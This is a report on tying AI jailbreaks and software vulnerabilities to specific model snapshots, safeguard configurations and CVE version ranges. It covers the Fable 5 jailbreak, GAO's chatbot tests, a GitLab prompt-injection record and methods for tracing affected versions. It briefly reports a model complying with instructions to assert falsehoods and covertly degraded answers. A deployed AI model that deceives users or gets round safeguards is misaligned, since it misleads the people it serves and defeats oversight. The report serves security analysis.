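# Attributing AI safety flaws and jailbreaks to specific model versions and deployment configurations

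## What an affected-version claim says, and what makes up a deployed AI system

A flaw in an AI system is a condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety or security policy. "Flaw" is broader than "vulnerability", which in software security usually means a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A chatbot that gives dangerous dosing advice unprompted has a flaw even if nobody attacked it. People discover many flaws through jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Attributing a flaw means working out which systems have it. The result is an affected-version claim, a statement of which versions or configurations have the flaw.

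Software security has long published such claims as CVE records, which are public entries in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Each record identifies one software vulnerability and the products it affects, usually with version numbers. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the vendor, assigns the identifier and publishes the record. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and product identifiers to some records. A company can compare these records with its list of installed software to see which machines need attention. This comparison is much harder for AI systems because a report often gives little more than a model's name.

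### "Fable 5 can be jailbroken"

In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few trusted partners could use. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that the company had to infer that the concern was a jailbreak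 of Fable 5.

On its own, the sentence "Fable 5 can be jailbroken" does not identify a snapshot, which is one dated release of a model under an identifier that should always point to the same thing. It also does not specify the product, and Anthropic offered Fable 5 through its own chat site, a coding tool, a developer platform and three outside cloud services. The reader cannot tell what instructions the model had received before the researchers' prompt, or which safeguards were running. The reader cannot even be sure that Fable 5 produced the response, because on some topics an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

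The missing date matters just as much. Anthropic trained a new safeguard before restoring access on 1 July, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If that figure is right, the sentence, which was true on 11 June, was close to false on 2 July.

Careful investigators leave similar gaps, sometimes on purpose. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covertly tested four chatbots and obtained information from each that could help someone plan an attack. It published the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence*. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* gives the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and notes that GAO labelled the platforms A to D so that nobody could match a plan to a company. "Claude 4" is imprecise, because Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 affair names five models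 whose numbers begin with 4, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8, though some may have come out after GAO's tests.

GAO had a sound reason to withhold its prompts, and it acknowledged the limits of its tests. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO accepted three of Anthropic's points: the results described the chatbots only as they were when tested, the number of trials was too small to be statistically significant, and nobody could use the results to rank one platform against another. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, and OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often. GAO did not verify the replay in its report. Even if OpenAI's result is accurate,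 it applies to Astra and does not change the finding about the spring models.

### The claim as a set

An affected-version claim can be wrong in two ways. Let R be the set of versions that the record lists as affected, and T the set of versions that have the flaw. The overstatement is R \ T, the listed versions that do not have the flaw. The understatement is T \ R, the versions that have the flaw but are not listed. The claim is correct only when R = T.

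A single affected-version claim can easily include unaffected versions and omit affected ones. Suppose a program has five releases, 1.0 to 1.4, and the developer introduces a bug in 1.1 and fixes it in 1.4. A researcher finds the bug in 1.2, assumes every earlier release has it too, and never tests 1.3. The record then lists "1.2 and earlier" as affected, which wrongly includes 1.0 and omits 1.3.

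| Version | Has the flaw (T) | Listed as affected (R) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no | yes | overstated |
| 1.1 | yes | yes | correct |
| 1.2 | yes | yes | correct |
| 1.3 | yes | no | understated |
| 1.4 | no | no | correct |

Here R \ T = {1.0} and T \ R = {1.3}, so the record wrongly lists 1.0 as affected and omits 1.3. Both R and T have three members, so the record still gives the correct number of affected versions. The two errors can compound, because a user who relies on the record might move from the unaffected 1.0 to 1.3 and so introduce the bug.

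T also depends on how the flaw is worded. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it names, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. T therefore has at least nine members if the flaw is "will write this demonstration". If the flaw is "a prompt gets past the safeguards that should block this request", the evidence supports including only Fable 5 as Anthropic ran it before the repair.

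Anthropic used the comparison to argue that the jailbreak was minor, since it gave an attacker nothing that weaker models would not. That is a fair argument about severity, though it comes from an interested party, and it has no bearing on whether the bypass existed. Under the second wording, Mythos 5 drops out of T because Anthropic had deliberately relaxed those safeguards for defensive work, so there was less to bypass. Reading "affected: Fable 5 and Mythos 5" into the export order therefore means choosing a definition of the flaw that the government never gave.

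### What a request passes through

For installed software, a version number usually identifies one set of files. A hosted AI system has a configuration, which is everything that shapes its behaviour, including the weights, system prompt, classifiers, tools, sampling settings, serving software and routing. Providers arrange these differently, but a typical request reaches them in roughly the following order.

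A request starts in a product, such as a chat site or a coding assistant, or in a customer's own program. The product usually adds a system prompt, instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's input. Editing these instructions can turn an answer into a refusal without any change to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the successors to the June models, reports that the safety instructions in the chat site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

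Each request includes a model name, which the provider maps to a particular model. Some names are snapshot identifiers, while others are aliases that the provider may point at a different snapshot at any time, so the same customer code can reach different models on different days. Routing is the broader process of choosing which model and machines handle a request. A new routing rule can send difficult or sensitive requests to a different model even though the name in the request stays the same.

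Many systems also have a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block them. Retraining the classifier changes what gets blocked without changing the main model. In Fable 5, triggering the classifier also reroutes the request to a less capable model.

If the request gets through, it reaches the weights, the numbers set during training that have the most influence on how the model responds. Training an existing model further produces a fine-tune, which has different weights and may no longer refuse some requests that the original refused. A company that swaps a fine-tune into its customer-service bot does not have to rename the bot. Serving software runs the weights on the provider's hardware, and an update that stores them at lower numerical precision to save memory can change whether the model refuses a borderline request. The sampling settings control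 how randomly the model picks each next piece of text, so a prompt that fails at one setting may succeed at another.

The model may also have tools, such as web search, file access or the ability to run code. A new tool can bring hostile text into the conversation from outside, and it can turn a bad answer into a bad action. A second classifier may check the reply and cut it off after the model has written something prohibited. Loosening that classifier lets the user see prohibited text that the model was already writing. Some safeguards act later. International Business Times UK reports that one of the companies in GAO's test suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, and that two others removed portions of chat histories, though the auditors could not tell whether those removals were safety measures or errors.

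### One set of weights under two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have different names but the same weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the launch, describes them this way, and Anthropic confirms it, calling them "two configurations" of one model with "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is the general release, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations, and it also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

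A jailbreak that works by evading Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier is a finding about Fable 5.1, and may be irrelevant to Mythos 5.1 customers whose deployments lack that classifier. A flaw in the weights, however, could affect both models because they share the same weights. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complies somewhat more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. Fable 5.1 probably does too, since its extra safeguards target other subjects, but this is an inference until someone tests it.

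The name "Mythos 5.1" is imprecise. The system card describes it as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place, but as having none in a passage on how the company ran its evaluations. These are presumably two set-ups, one for customers and one for measuring what the model can do without safeguards. A result from the second could easily overstate what a customer will encounter. Anthropic states in each section which of the two named configurations it evaluated, which is more than most jailbreak reports do. It also uses "snapshot" for states of the model saved during training, most of which the public never sees, so readers need to check what the word refers to each time it appears.

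Safeguards change measured ability as well as safety. The blogger paddo points to a 5.1-point gap between the two configurations on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards that were triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In the same post, paddo claims that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. If that is right, it would be wrong to attribute those attacks to Fable 5.1's weights. But this is one blogger's interpretation, and an attribution should not rest on it.

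### Where AI departs from the software pattern

A conventional bug is usually present in a given build or absent from it, even if it takes some effort to trigger. A language model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth. Whether a configuration "has" the flaw then depends on its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produced the prohibited result, under stated conditions and a stated scoring rule. Write p(c) for the rate of configuration c, and choose a threshold θ above which the flaw counts as present. Then

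T = { c : p(c) > θ }

and a different θ gives a different T. Anthropic's figure for the repaired Fable 5 shows the difficulty. If the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in just over 99% of cases, slightly under 1% get through. With θ at zero the repaired system is still affected; with θ at 5% it is not. The scoring rule matters too, because Anthropic adds that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker would need. A scorer who counts only useful replies could record no successes at all.

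Users of a hosted model also cannot examine the model they are testing. They get back only text and whatever labels the provider attaches, whereas users of an installed program can compute a checksum of the file and keep a copy for later. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that before the June suspension even professional testers could not readily tell whether a Mythos-class model or a lesser one was answering as Fable 5. It also charts a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

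One launch safeguard was invisible to users. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes it as a covert limit on people trying to build a competing frontier model. WinBuzzer (2026) describes hidden changes to answers when distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs) was suspected, and reports that Anthropic apologised within days and promised a visible fallback. Models with downloadable weights are easier to check because anyone can verify the file, but a user who reaches such a model through someone else's server must still trust a label.

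The provider can also change the system without changing its name. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in July and again in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the August change, a retrained classifier, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, blocked biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 might therefore have answered a harmless biology question sent to "Fable 5" in June, while Fable 5 itself might have answered the same question in August. For a system like this, the members of R and T have to be configurations with dates attached.

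## Reading the affected-versions part of a CVE record

For ordinary software, R has a standard written form, the "affected" block in every CVE record. A scanner, which compares an inventory of installed software with published vulnerabilities, can use that block to work out whether a given version is in R. The comparison is mechanical, but its inputs are easy to get wrong. For example, an author can make a claim about hundreds of versions by leaving one setting unchanged.

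### Who writes the record, and who adds to it

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) writes the record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first opportunity to assign an identifier to the CNA whose scope best fits the product. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and directs another CNA to assign the identifier. There were 498 CNAs on 30 March 2026, according to Alrich's *Why is PURL so important for software security?* (2026).

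Whoever writes a CVE record may know the product's source code and release history well, or hardly at all. GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and managing code, wrote the record for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in its own product. The security company Tenable wrote the one for CVE-2025-36730, a flaw in the AI coding editor Windsurf. An outside researcher often has only the releases they managed to install.

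The CVE rules place fairly light duties on CNAs for version data. A CNA must name one or more products with the flaw, and the rules give versions and dates as examples of details that can identify a product. The CNA must mark at least one product as affected or unknown. The rules recommend that it also identify fixed versions and resolve an unknown status within a reasonable time, although the status can stay unknown if nobody has investigated. They do not require CNAs to test every release. They also recommend correcting materially wrong information, but CNAs may weigh the cost of an update and the age of the record. The CVE Program does not apply rule changes to existing records, so records from different years may meet different standards.

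The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs NVD, which then adds its own data to some records. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that an analyst reads the record's references, searches for other public information, picks a category of weakness, supplies a severity score if the record lacks one, and writes a machine-readable statement of which products and versions are vulnerable. NIST admits that this statement may have gaps. The CNA, not NIST, controls the prose description. A reader can therefore find two version ranges for one flaw, one from the CNA and one from NIST, which have different access to the product.

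### The fields of the "affected" block

CVE records are written in JSON, a plain-text format that stores data in named fields. A working group maintains the record format, and the CVE Board makes the final decision on changes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Record Format*. The definitions below come from the program's *CVE JSON record format*, which covers version 5.0. Later versions have added fields. The GitLab values come from *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page where CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces several records in full.

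| Field | What it holds | In CVE-2024-3303 |
|---|---|---|
| product | the product's name, alongside the vendor's | GitLab |
| version | a single version, or the start of a range | 16.0; 17.7; 17.8 |
| status | affected, unaffected or unknown | affected, for all three ranges |
| lessThan | an upper limit outside the range | 17.6.5; 17.7.4; 17.8.2 |
| lessThanOrEqual | an upper limit inside the range | absent |
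| versionType | the numbering system that puts versions in order | semver |
| changes | points inside a range where the status switches | absent |
| defaultStatus | the status of every version that no entry covers | unaffected |

The affected-versions block is a list, so one record can cover several products. The author identifies each product by vendor and product name, or by a package collection and the package's name within it. Optional fields can narrow the claim to certain platforms, modules or source files. If the author leaves out the platforms, the claim applies to all relevant ones.

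An entry with only a version and a status describes one release. Adding an upper limit turns it into a range that includes the starting version, and by convention a start of 0 means the earliest version. The lessThan field holds the first release outside the range, usually the one with the fix, and lessThanOrEqual holds the last release inside it. The CVE website shows an excluded limit as "before" and an included one as "through", as the CVE Program's *CVE Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* explains. An asterisk as the limit extends the range to every later version, including those not yet written.

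The versionType field determines what "less than" means. "Semver" means semantic versioning, which compares versions number by number, so 17.10.0 comes after 17.6.5. A tool that compares them as text would put 17.10.0 first, because the character 1 sorts before 6, and would wrongly include it in GitLab's range from 16.0 to 17.6.5. Strict semantic versioning also requires three numbers, so the tool must read GitLab's 16.0 as 16.0.0. The value "custom" defines no order. The CVE Program keeps it mainly for converting older data and advises against using it.

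Readers are most likely to overlook the defaultStatus field. If the author of a record omits it, the format treats the status of every unlisted version as unknown. But many CNAs write their records in Vulnogram, a web-based editor that marks unlisted versions as not affected unless the author chooses otherwise, according to a December 2025 guide from the CVE Program. Someone who tests one release, enters it and accepts the default has therefore claimed that every other release is not affected.

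Tenable's Windsurf record fits that pattern. It lists version 1.10.7 as affected, gives "unaffected" as the default status, and carries Vulnogram's label. Tenable may have checked the neighbouring releases, but the entry would look the same if it had tested only 1.10.7 and left the default unchanged. If 1.10.6 has the same flaw, the record understates the range of affected versions.

The Windsurf record also shows where the format fits AI products badly. In the description, Tenable places the flaw in Windsurf's Write mode with the SWE-1 model, but the affected block lists only the editor's version. Tenable could have put the mode and model in Vulnogram's optional field for the configuration required for exposure. That would help a human reader, but the matching procedure does not use that field, so a scanner that relies on the affected block would flag every copy of 1.10.7, whatever model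 its user had chosen.

### Deciding whether version x is covered

Suppose a reader has version x of a product and has confirmed that the record covers the product and platform. The CVE Program gives this procedure for finding the status of x:

1. Take the entries in the order in which the record lists them.
2. If an entry has no upper limit, it matches only when x equals its version. Return its status.
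3. If an entry has an upper limit, it matches when version ≤ x < lessThan, or when version ≤ x ≤ lessThanOrEqual, in the order that versionType defines. Start with the entry's status, then apply in ascending order each change located at or below x. Return the result.
4. If no entry matches, return defaultStatus. If the record has no defaultStatus, return unknown.

The procedure stops at the first match. If two entries overlap and disagree, the result depends on which one the author listed first.

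GitLab's flaw is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a language model will read and follow as instructions. Here the attacker could extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's tracker that only some users may see. GitLab recorded the affected versions as

R = [16.0, 17.6.5) ∪ [17.7, 17.7.4) ∪ [17.8, 17.8.2)

where a square bracket includes the endpoint and a round one excludes it. Four versions show how the procedure works:

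| x | 16.0 ≤ x < 17.6.5 | 17.7 ≤ x < 17.7.4 | 17.8 ≤ x < 17.8.2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6.4 | yes | – | – | affected |
| 17.6.5 | no | no | no | unaffected, by default |
| 17.7.3 | no | yes | – | affected |
| 15.11 | no | no | no | unaffected, by default |

The procedure returns the same status for 17.6.5 and 15.11, but the evidence for each is different. GitLab put the fix in 17.6.5, and elsewhere in the record it tells users to upgrade to that version. It doesn't explain why the range starts at 16.0. The vulnerable feature may have first shipped in that release, or GitLab may not have checked earlier ones. Both of the record's references require permission to open, so an outside reader can't use them to find out which. If GitLab had omitted defaultStatus, the procedure would have returned unknown for both versions, and a cautious scanner would have flagged 17.6.5 even though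 it contains the fix.

The record needs three ranges because GitLab was maintaining three branches, 17.6, 17.7 and 17.8, and put the fix into each. As a result, 17.6.5 contains the fix, but the higher-numbered 17.7.0 does not. A single range from 16.0 to before 17.8.2 would wrongly include the repaired 17.6.5 and 17.7.4. Ending the range before 17.6.5 would omit the affected versions 17.7.0 to 17.7.3, 17.8.0 and 17.8.1.

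GitLab could have expressed the same set as one range with status changes inside it. The range would start at 16.0 as affected and end before 17.8.2. The status would become unaffected at 17.6.5, affected at 17.7, unaffected at 17.7.4 and affected again at 17.8. Version 17.7.3 comes after the first two changes, so it is affected, as before. The CVE Program warns against assuming that the changes are listed in order. If the 17.6.5 change were listed last, a tool that didn't sort the list would apply it last and return "unaffected" for 17.7.3.

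Some authors who did not know where the affected range starts or ends have entered "unspecified" in the version field, which accepts any text of up to 1,024 characters. If this is listed as a single affected version, a scanner finds no match, because no installed release has that name. The scanner then uses the default status, and if that is "unaffected", it clears every installation of a product that the author meant to warn people about.

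If a range starts at "unspecified", the scanner has to evaluate whether "unspecified" ≤ x, which has no defined answer. One tool might read the word as 0 and flag everything below the upper limit, while another might discard the entry. An author who believes that all early releases have the flaw can start the range at 0, and one who doesn't know can mark the range unknown, so that users at least know there is something to check.

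### Tying the record to an inventory

Before it can compare versions, a scanner has to establish that the record and the inventory refer to the same product. A person can see that "GitLab" and "gitlab-ee" are probably the same thing, but to a program they are different strings. Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) deals with this by giving each product a structured name from a shared dictionary, which NVD maintains. GitLab's record contains the name

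`cpe:2.3:a:gitlab:gitlab:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

in which "a" stands for application, the next two parts are the vendor and the product, and each asterisk matches anything. The first asterisk is in the position for the version, so on its own the name covers every GitLab release ever made. A scanner has to combine it with the three ranges.

Another asterisk is in the software edition position. GitLab's description limits the flaw to GitLab EE, its Enterprise Edition, but the CPE name and the product field do not include that limit. A scanner could therefore flag a Community Edition installation at 17.6.4. If the description is right, the machine-readable fields overstate which installations are affected, and only someone who reads the description will notice.

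CPE statements can also contain version ranges. Version 5.1.1 of the format introduced an optional block for these statements, using the same syntax as NVD. *CVE Record Format version 5.2.0*, a page of release notes from the CVE Program, recommends that CNAs keep this block as close as possible to the affected block.

The affected block and the CPE block disagree in CVE-2025-64318, Salesforce's record for its programming tool Anypoint Code Builder. The affected block covers versions before 1.12.1, which matches the description, but the CPE block covers only versions before 1.11.6. A user running 1.11.6 is therefore affected according to the first block but not the second. Salesforce had published CVE-2025-10875 for the same product five minutes earlier, with 1.11.6 as the limit throughout, so it probably carried that number over by mistake. The two blocks still disagreed after Salesforce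 updated the record a week later.

Package URLs identify software by where people download it. For example, `pkg:pypi/requests` is the package named requests on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. An inventory tool can usually build such a name from information an installer already has, without consulting a central dictionary. The CVE Program added package URLs to the record format in version 5.2.0, on 29 October 2025. They are optional and must not include a version, because it could conflict with the entry's version field.

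Package URLs in an inventory generally end with a version, after an "@" sign. The scanner has to remove the version, compare the rest with the record, and then put the version through the matching procedure. The CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) describe package URLs and CPE names as complementary. That seems right, since a package URL suits an open-source library on a public index, while many commercial products aren't on one and need a CPE name.

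OSV, a separate record format for open-source vulnerabilities, can define the affected range without version numbers by using commits, the saved changes in a project's source code. The record lists the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit or commits that fixed it. A copy of the code is affected if its history includes the introducing commit and none of the fixing ones. If a flaw is fixed separately on three maintained branches, the record lists one introducing commit and three fixes, and the project's history determines which releases are affected. The method works only if the introducing commit is accurate, which can be hard to establish, and users know which commit their copy came from.

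CVE records can also use commits, with "git" as the versionType and the address of a repository used to determine the order of the commits. GitLab's record includes a repository address but gives its ranges in version numbers. All of these methods work only if users can find out exactly what they have installed. Customers of a hosted model generally cannot, which is one reason it is hard to decide what a CVE record for an AI system should name.

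### NVD since April 2026

For years scanners could count on NVD to supply CPE data that a CNA had left out. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to "enrich" every record with its own data. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a security conference that day, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

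NIST now gives priority to records that meet at least one of three criteria:

- The vulnerability is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps. NIST aims to enrich these within one business day of their addition to the catalogue.
- The US federal government uses the software.
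- The software is "critical" under Executive Order 14028. The definition covers, among other things, software that runs with elevated privileges, controls access to data, or has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.

The definition of critical software leaves a lot of room for interpretation. An AI coding assistant that runs commands on a developer's machine could plausibly qualify, while a chat widget on a shop's website probably would not. NIST still lists all other records in NVD, but labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also moved all unenriched records published in NVD before 1 March 2026, a backlog that had been growing since early 2024, into a "Not Scheduled" category. None of these records was in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

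NIST also no longer reanalyses every record that a CNA edits after enrichment. It now reanalyses one only when it is aware of a change that materially affects its own data. A corrected version range ought to qualify, but NIST has to notice it first. Until then, NVD may keep showing the old range beside the CNA's new one. If the two disagree, a reader should check the dates before deciding which to trust.

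CNAs can supply CPE names themselves, as GitLab did, but the CVE Program does not require it. Its guide describes adding them through Vulnogram as manual editing of the underlying JSON, "not a reliable or scalable process". A record can therefore go without a CPE name indefinitely. R stays the same, because the CNA's affected block still covers the same versions, but a scanner that searches by CPE name won't find the record and so never reaches the version comparison.

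The scanner then reports no finding, just as it would for a version outside the affected range. Tenable's record for Windsurf contains neither a CPE name nor a package URL. Unless NVD or another database supplies an identifier, a scanner that depends on one will return nothing even for 1.10.7, the only version Tenable listed as affected. A user who needs a reliable answer can search the CVE list by vendor and product name and run the matching procedure on the CNA's block. They can also email NIST to request enrichment, which NIST will schedule "as resources allow".

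## Checking whether a recorded version range is right

A scanner can follow the matching procedure perfectly and still give the wrong answer, because the range in the record may be wrong. With open-source software anyone can check, since the project's repository keeps past states of the code. The check has five steps:

1. Find the commit that fixed the flaw. The record's references often link to it. If they don't, search the project's history for the bug number or the CVE identifier.
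2. Identify the code that made the flaw possible. It is often among the lines that the fix changed, but not always.
3. Trace that code back to the commit that introduced the flaw, and find the first release that includes the commit.
4. Do the same on every branch that the project maintains, since developers may have fixed one branch later than another, or not at all.
5. Build the releases on either side of each boundary and try to trigger the flaw in them.

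In the last step, checking a single unbroken range takes four builds: the release just before the range, the first and last releases inside it, and the release just after. GitLab's record for CVE-2024-3303 has three ranges, so checking it would take about ten.

In *Clovery*, Kim, Kang and colleagues found an error this way in the record for CVE-2018-19210, a flaw in the image file library LibTIFF. The record lists version 4.0.9 as affected and 4.0.10 as fixed. The researchers found that the source code of 4.0.10 lacked the fix, and they triggered the flaw in that release with a known attack input.

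A failed attempt to trigger a flaw proves much less than a successful one. An input written for one version often fails on another because of small differences in the code, according to *LLMBisect* (2025), a paper on automating this kind of tracing. A tester who gets no crash from an old release should therefore read that release's code before calling it unaffected.

### Tracing a fix back to the fault

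Tracing by hand is slow. In *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), annotators with eight years of relevant experience spent about half a person-hour on each flaw. Most automated methods derive from SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005 as a way to find the origins of ordinary bugs.

SZZ collects the lines that the fixing commit deleted or changed, assuming that those lines caused the bug. It then runs the repository's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed each line, and treats those commits as the origin. Researchers get a version range by counting every release between the origin and the fix as affected.

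Basic SZZ can get the range wrong because many commits edit a line without changing what it does. Suppose a developer writes an unsafe line in release 1.0, a colleague re-indents it in 1.4, and the project fixes it in 1.8. The blame command returns the re-indentation commit, so basic SZZ gives a range of 1.4 to 1.7 and misses releases 1.0 to 1.3. Later variants filter out some of these changes. AG-SZZ ignores blank lines, MA-SZZ skips operations such as renaming, and RA-SZZ skips refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*).

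V-SZZ, which Bao and colleagues designed for security flaws in 2022, continues tracing after the first blame step. If the file contained a similar line before the blamed commit, V-SZZ traces that line too, and repeats this until it reaches the earliest commit that touched the vulnerable code. In the example, it traces the line past the re-indentation to 1.0 and gives the full range. This method works well if the line has been unsafe since someone first wrote it.

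A line of code can be harmless when it is added and become part of a bug only after a later change. *LLMBisect* gives an example from the part of the Linux kernel that manages temperature sensors. One commit added a line that cleared a pointer. A later commit added a statement further down that used the pointer, and from then on the kernel could crash. Developers fixed the bug by deleting the older line. V-SZZ therefore picks the commit that added that line, and wrongly includes any release between the two commits in the range.

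Fixes that only add code cause a different problem, because V-SZZ has no deleted line to trace. A typical fix of this kind adds a missing length check. Of the 1,542 patches that Chen and colleagues collected, about 21% only added lines. Qi and colleagues propose D-SZZ, which finds the variables that the new code checks or corrects, then traces older statements that use them.

Developers sometimes fix a bug in a different function from the one where it was introduced. In another kernel bug, the original commit added a timer in one place and the fix added a check in another. The clue linking them was in the fix's commit message, which mentioned a function that the original commit had edited. *LLMBisect* uses a language model to find such clues and to compare candidate commits side by side.

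### Scoring a range

The first section wrote R for the versions a record lists and T for the versions that have the flaw. Two standard measures compare them. Precision is the share of listed versions that are affected, and recall is the share of affected versions that the record lists:

precision = |R ∩ T| / |R|

recall = |R ∩ T| / |T|

Suppose a record lists 10 versions, 8 versions actually have the flaw, and 6 versions are in both groups. Precision is 6/10, or 60%, and recall is 6/8, or 75%. The record wrongly includes 4 versions and omits 2. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 67% here.

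An exact-match score is harsher because it counts a range as correct only when R = T, so a range with one wrong version out of a hundred scores the same as one that is wrong throughout. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of score to compare 12 tools on 1,128 flaws in nine C and C++ projects. The best tool, VCCFinder, got the exact range for 44.9% of the flaws. It found every affected version for 68.8% of them, though it sometimes included unaffected ones. Its F1 score across individual versions was higher, at 77.8%. V-SZZ got 41.5% of ranges exactly right, and the best combination of five tools, voting on each version, reached 55.0%.

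The researchers also examined 100 of the flaws by hand to see where the tools went wrong. V-SZZ traced the code too far back in 16 cases, didn't trace it far enough in 12, and missed the same fix on another branch in 13. Matching fixes across branches is hard because developers usually have to adapt a fix to each branch. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite found that only 9.37% of patches were identical across branches.

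The benchmark has its own weaknesses. The annotators produced the correct answers by tracing each project's history, so tools that work the same way may have an advantage over tools that compare code directly. Two annotators working independently initially disagreed on 11.9% of the flaws. The Linux kernel supplied 717 of the 1,128 flaws, so the results reflect the kernel more than software in general.

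Newer tools have much better reported results. *LLMBisect* reports 91% accuracy on the Linux kernel, but that is the share of flaw-introducing commits it identified, not the share of version ranges it got right. Qi and colleagues report F1 scores of 94.4% and 94.7% for identifying affected versions of the network tool tcpdump and the text editor Vim. Kim and colleagues report 97.4% for their tool, which is also called Clovery.

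In each case the team that built the tool also ran the test. The choice of flaws and how results are averaged can change the score a great deal. SEM-SZZ, an older tool, has an F1 score of 73.2% in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues but 84.2% in the Clovery evaluation. Someone checking a single record can use such a tool to find candidate commits, but should still read the code and test the boundaries of the version range.

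### How often the records are wrong

*The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) started from an oddity in NVD's records for Google's Chrome browser. By mid-2012, NVD listed 539 flaws in versions 1 to 12. For an average version, 99.5% of the listed flaws supposedly dated back to version 1, which would mean Chrome's developers had added almost no new ones in the next eleven versions.

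The researchers traced fixes in much the way SZZ does. They could check only 167 of the 539 entries, mostly because the other flaws were in outside projects that Chrome uses, such as the WebKit rendering engine, and Chrome's repository did not contain the fixes. Of the 167 entries, 134 (80%) had errors. Nguyen and Massacci sorted the wrongly listed versions into three types, which in this report's notation are:

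| Error type | Condition for a listed version v | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched-past | v < min(T) | v is older than every affected version |
| Future-version | v > max(T) | v is newer than every affected version |
| Beta | T is empty | the flaw existed only in unofficial releases |

Beta errors were rare compared with the other two types. All three types overstate which versions are affected. The error rates cover only the versions that NVD listed, so they do not measure how many affected versions it omitted. For a typical version of Chrome, about 25% of the flaws that the researchers could check were wrongly attributed to it. Even if every entry they could not check was right, the figure was above 7%.

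Nguyen and Massacci regard their error rate as a lower bound, since their method tends to count safe versions as affected. But the method could also miss affected versions. NVD listed CVE-2011-4080 as affecting versions 1 to 8, but Nguyen and Massacci traced it back only to version 3, because the last commit to change the oldest suspect line first appears there. If that commit merely reformatted the line, versions 1 and 2 also had the flaw and NVD was right. V-SZZ later tried to fix this weakness.

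In *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2019) built software to extract version numbers from CVE summaries and from reports on five security websites, and compared them with NVD's lists for 78,296 CVE identifiers. Only 59.82% of the reports and summaries gave exactly the same versions as NVD, though in 90.05% the two lists matched or one contained the other.

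In the other 40%, at least one source was wrong, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was NVD. Matching ranges can also be wrong, because one source may have copied the other. To find out which releases were vulnerable, Dong and colleagues randomly picked seven flaws on which sources disagreed and tested 185 releases, which took three researchers four months. They found the flaws in 64 releases, 12 of which had not appeared in any report.

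The table below shows NVD's scores, based on their results for six of the seven programs. It omits Libav because the researchers tested ten of its releases, while NVD listed 47.

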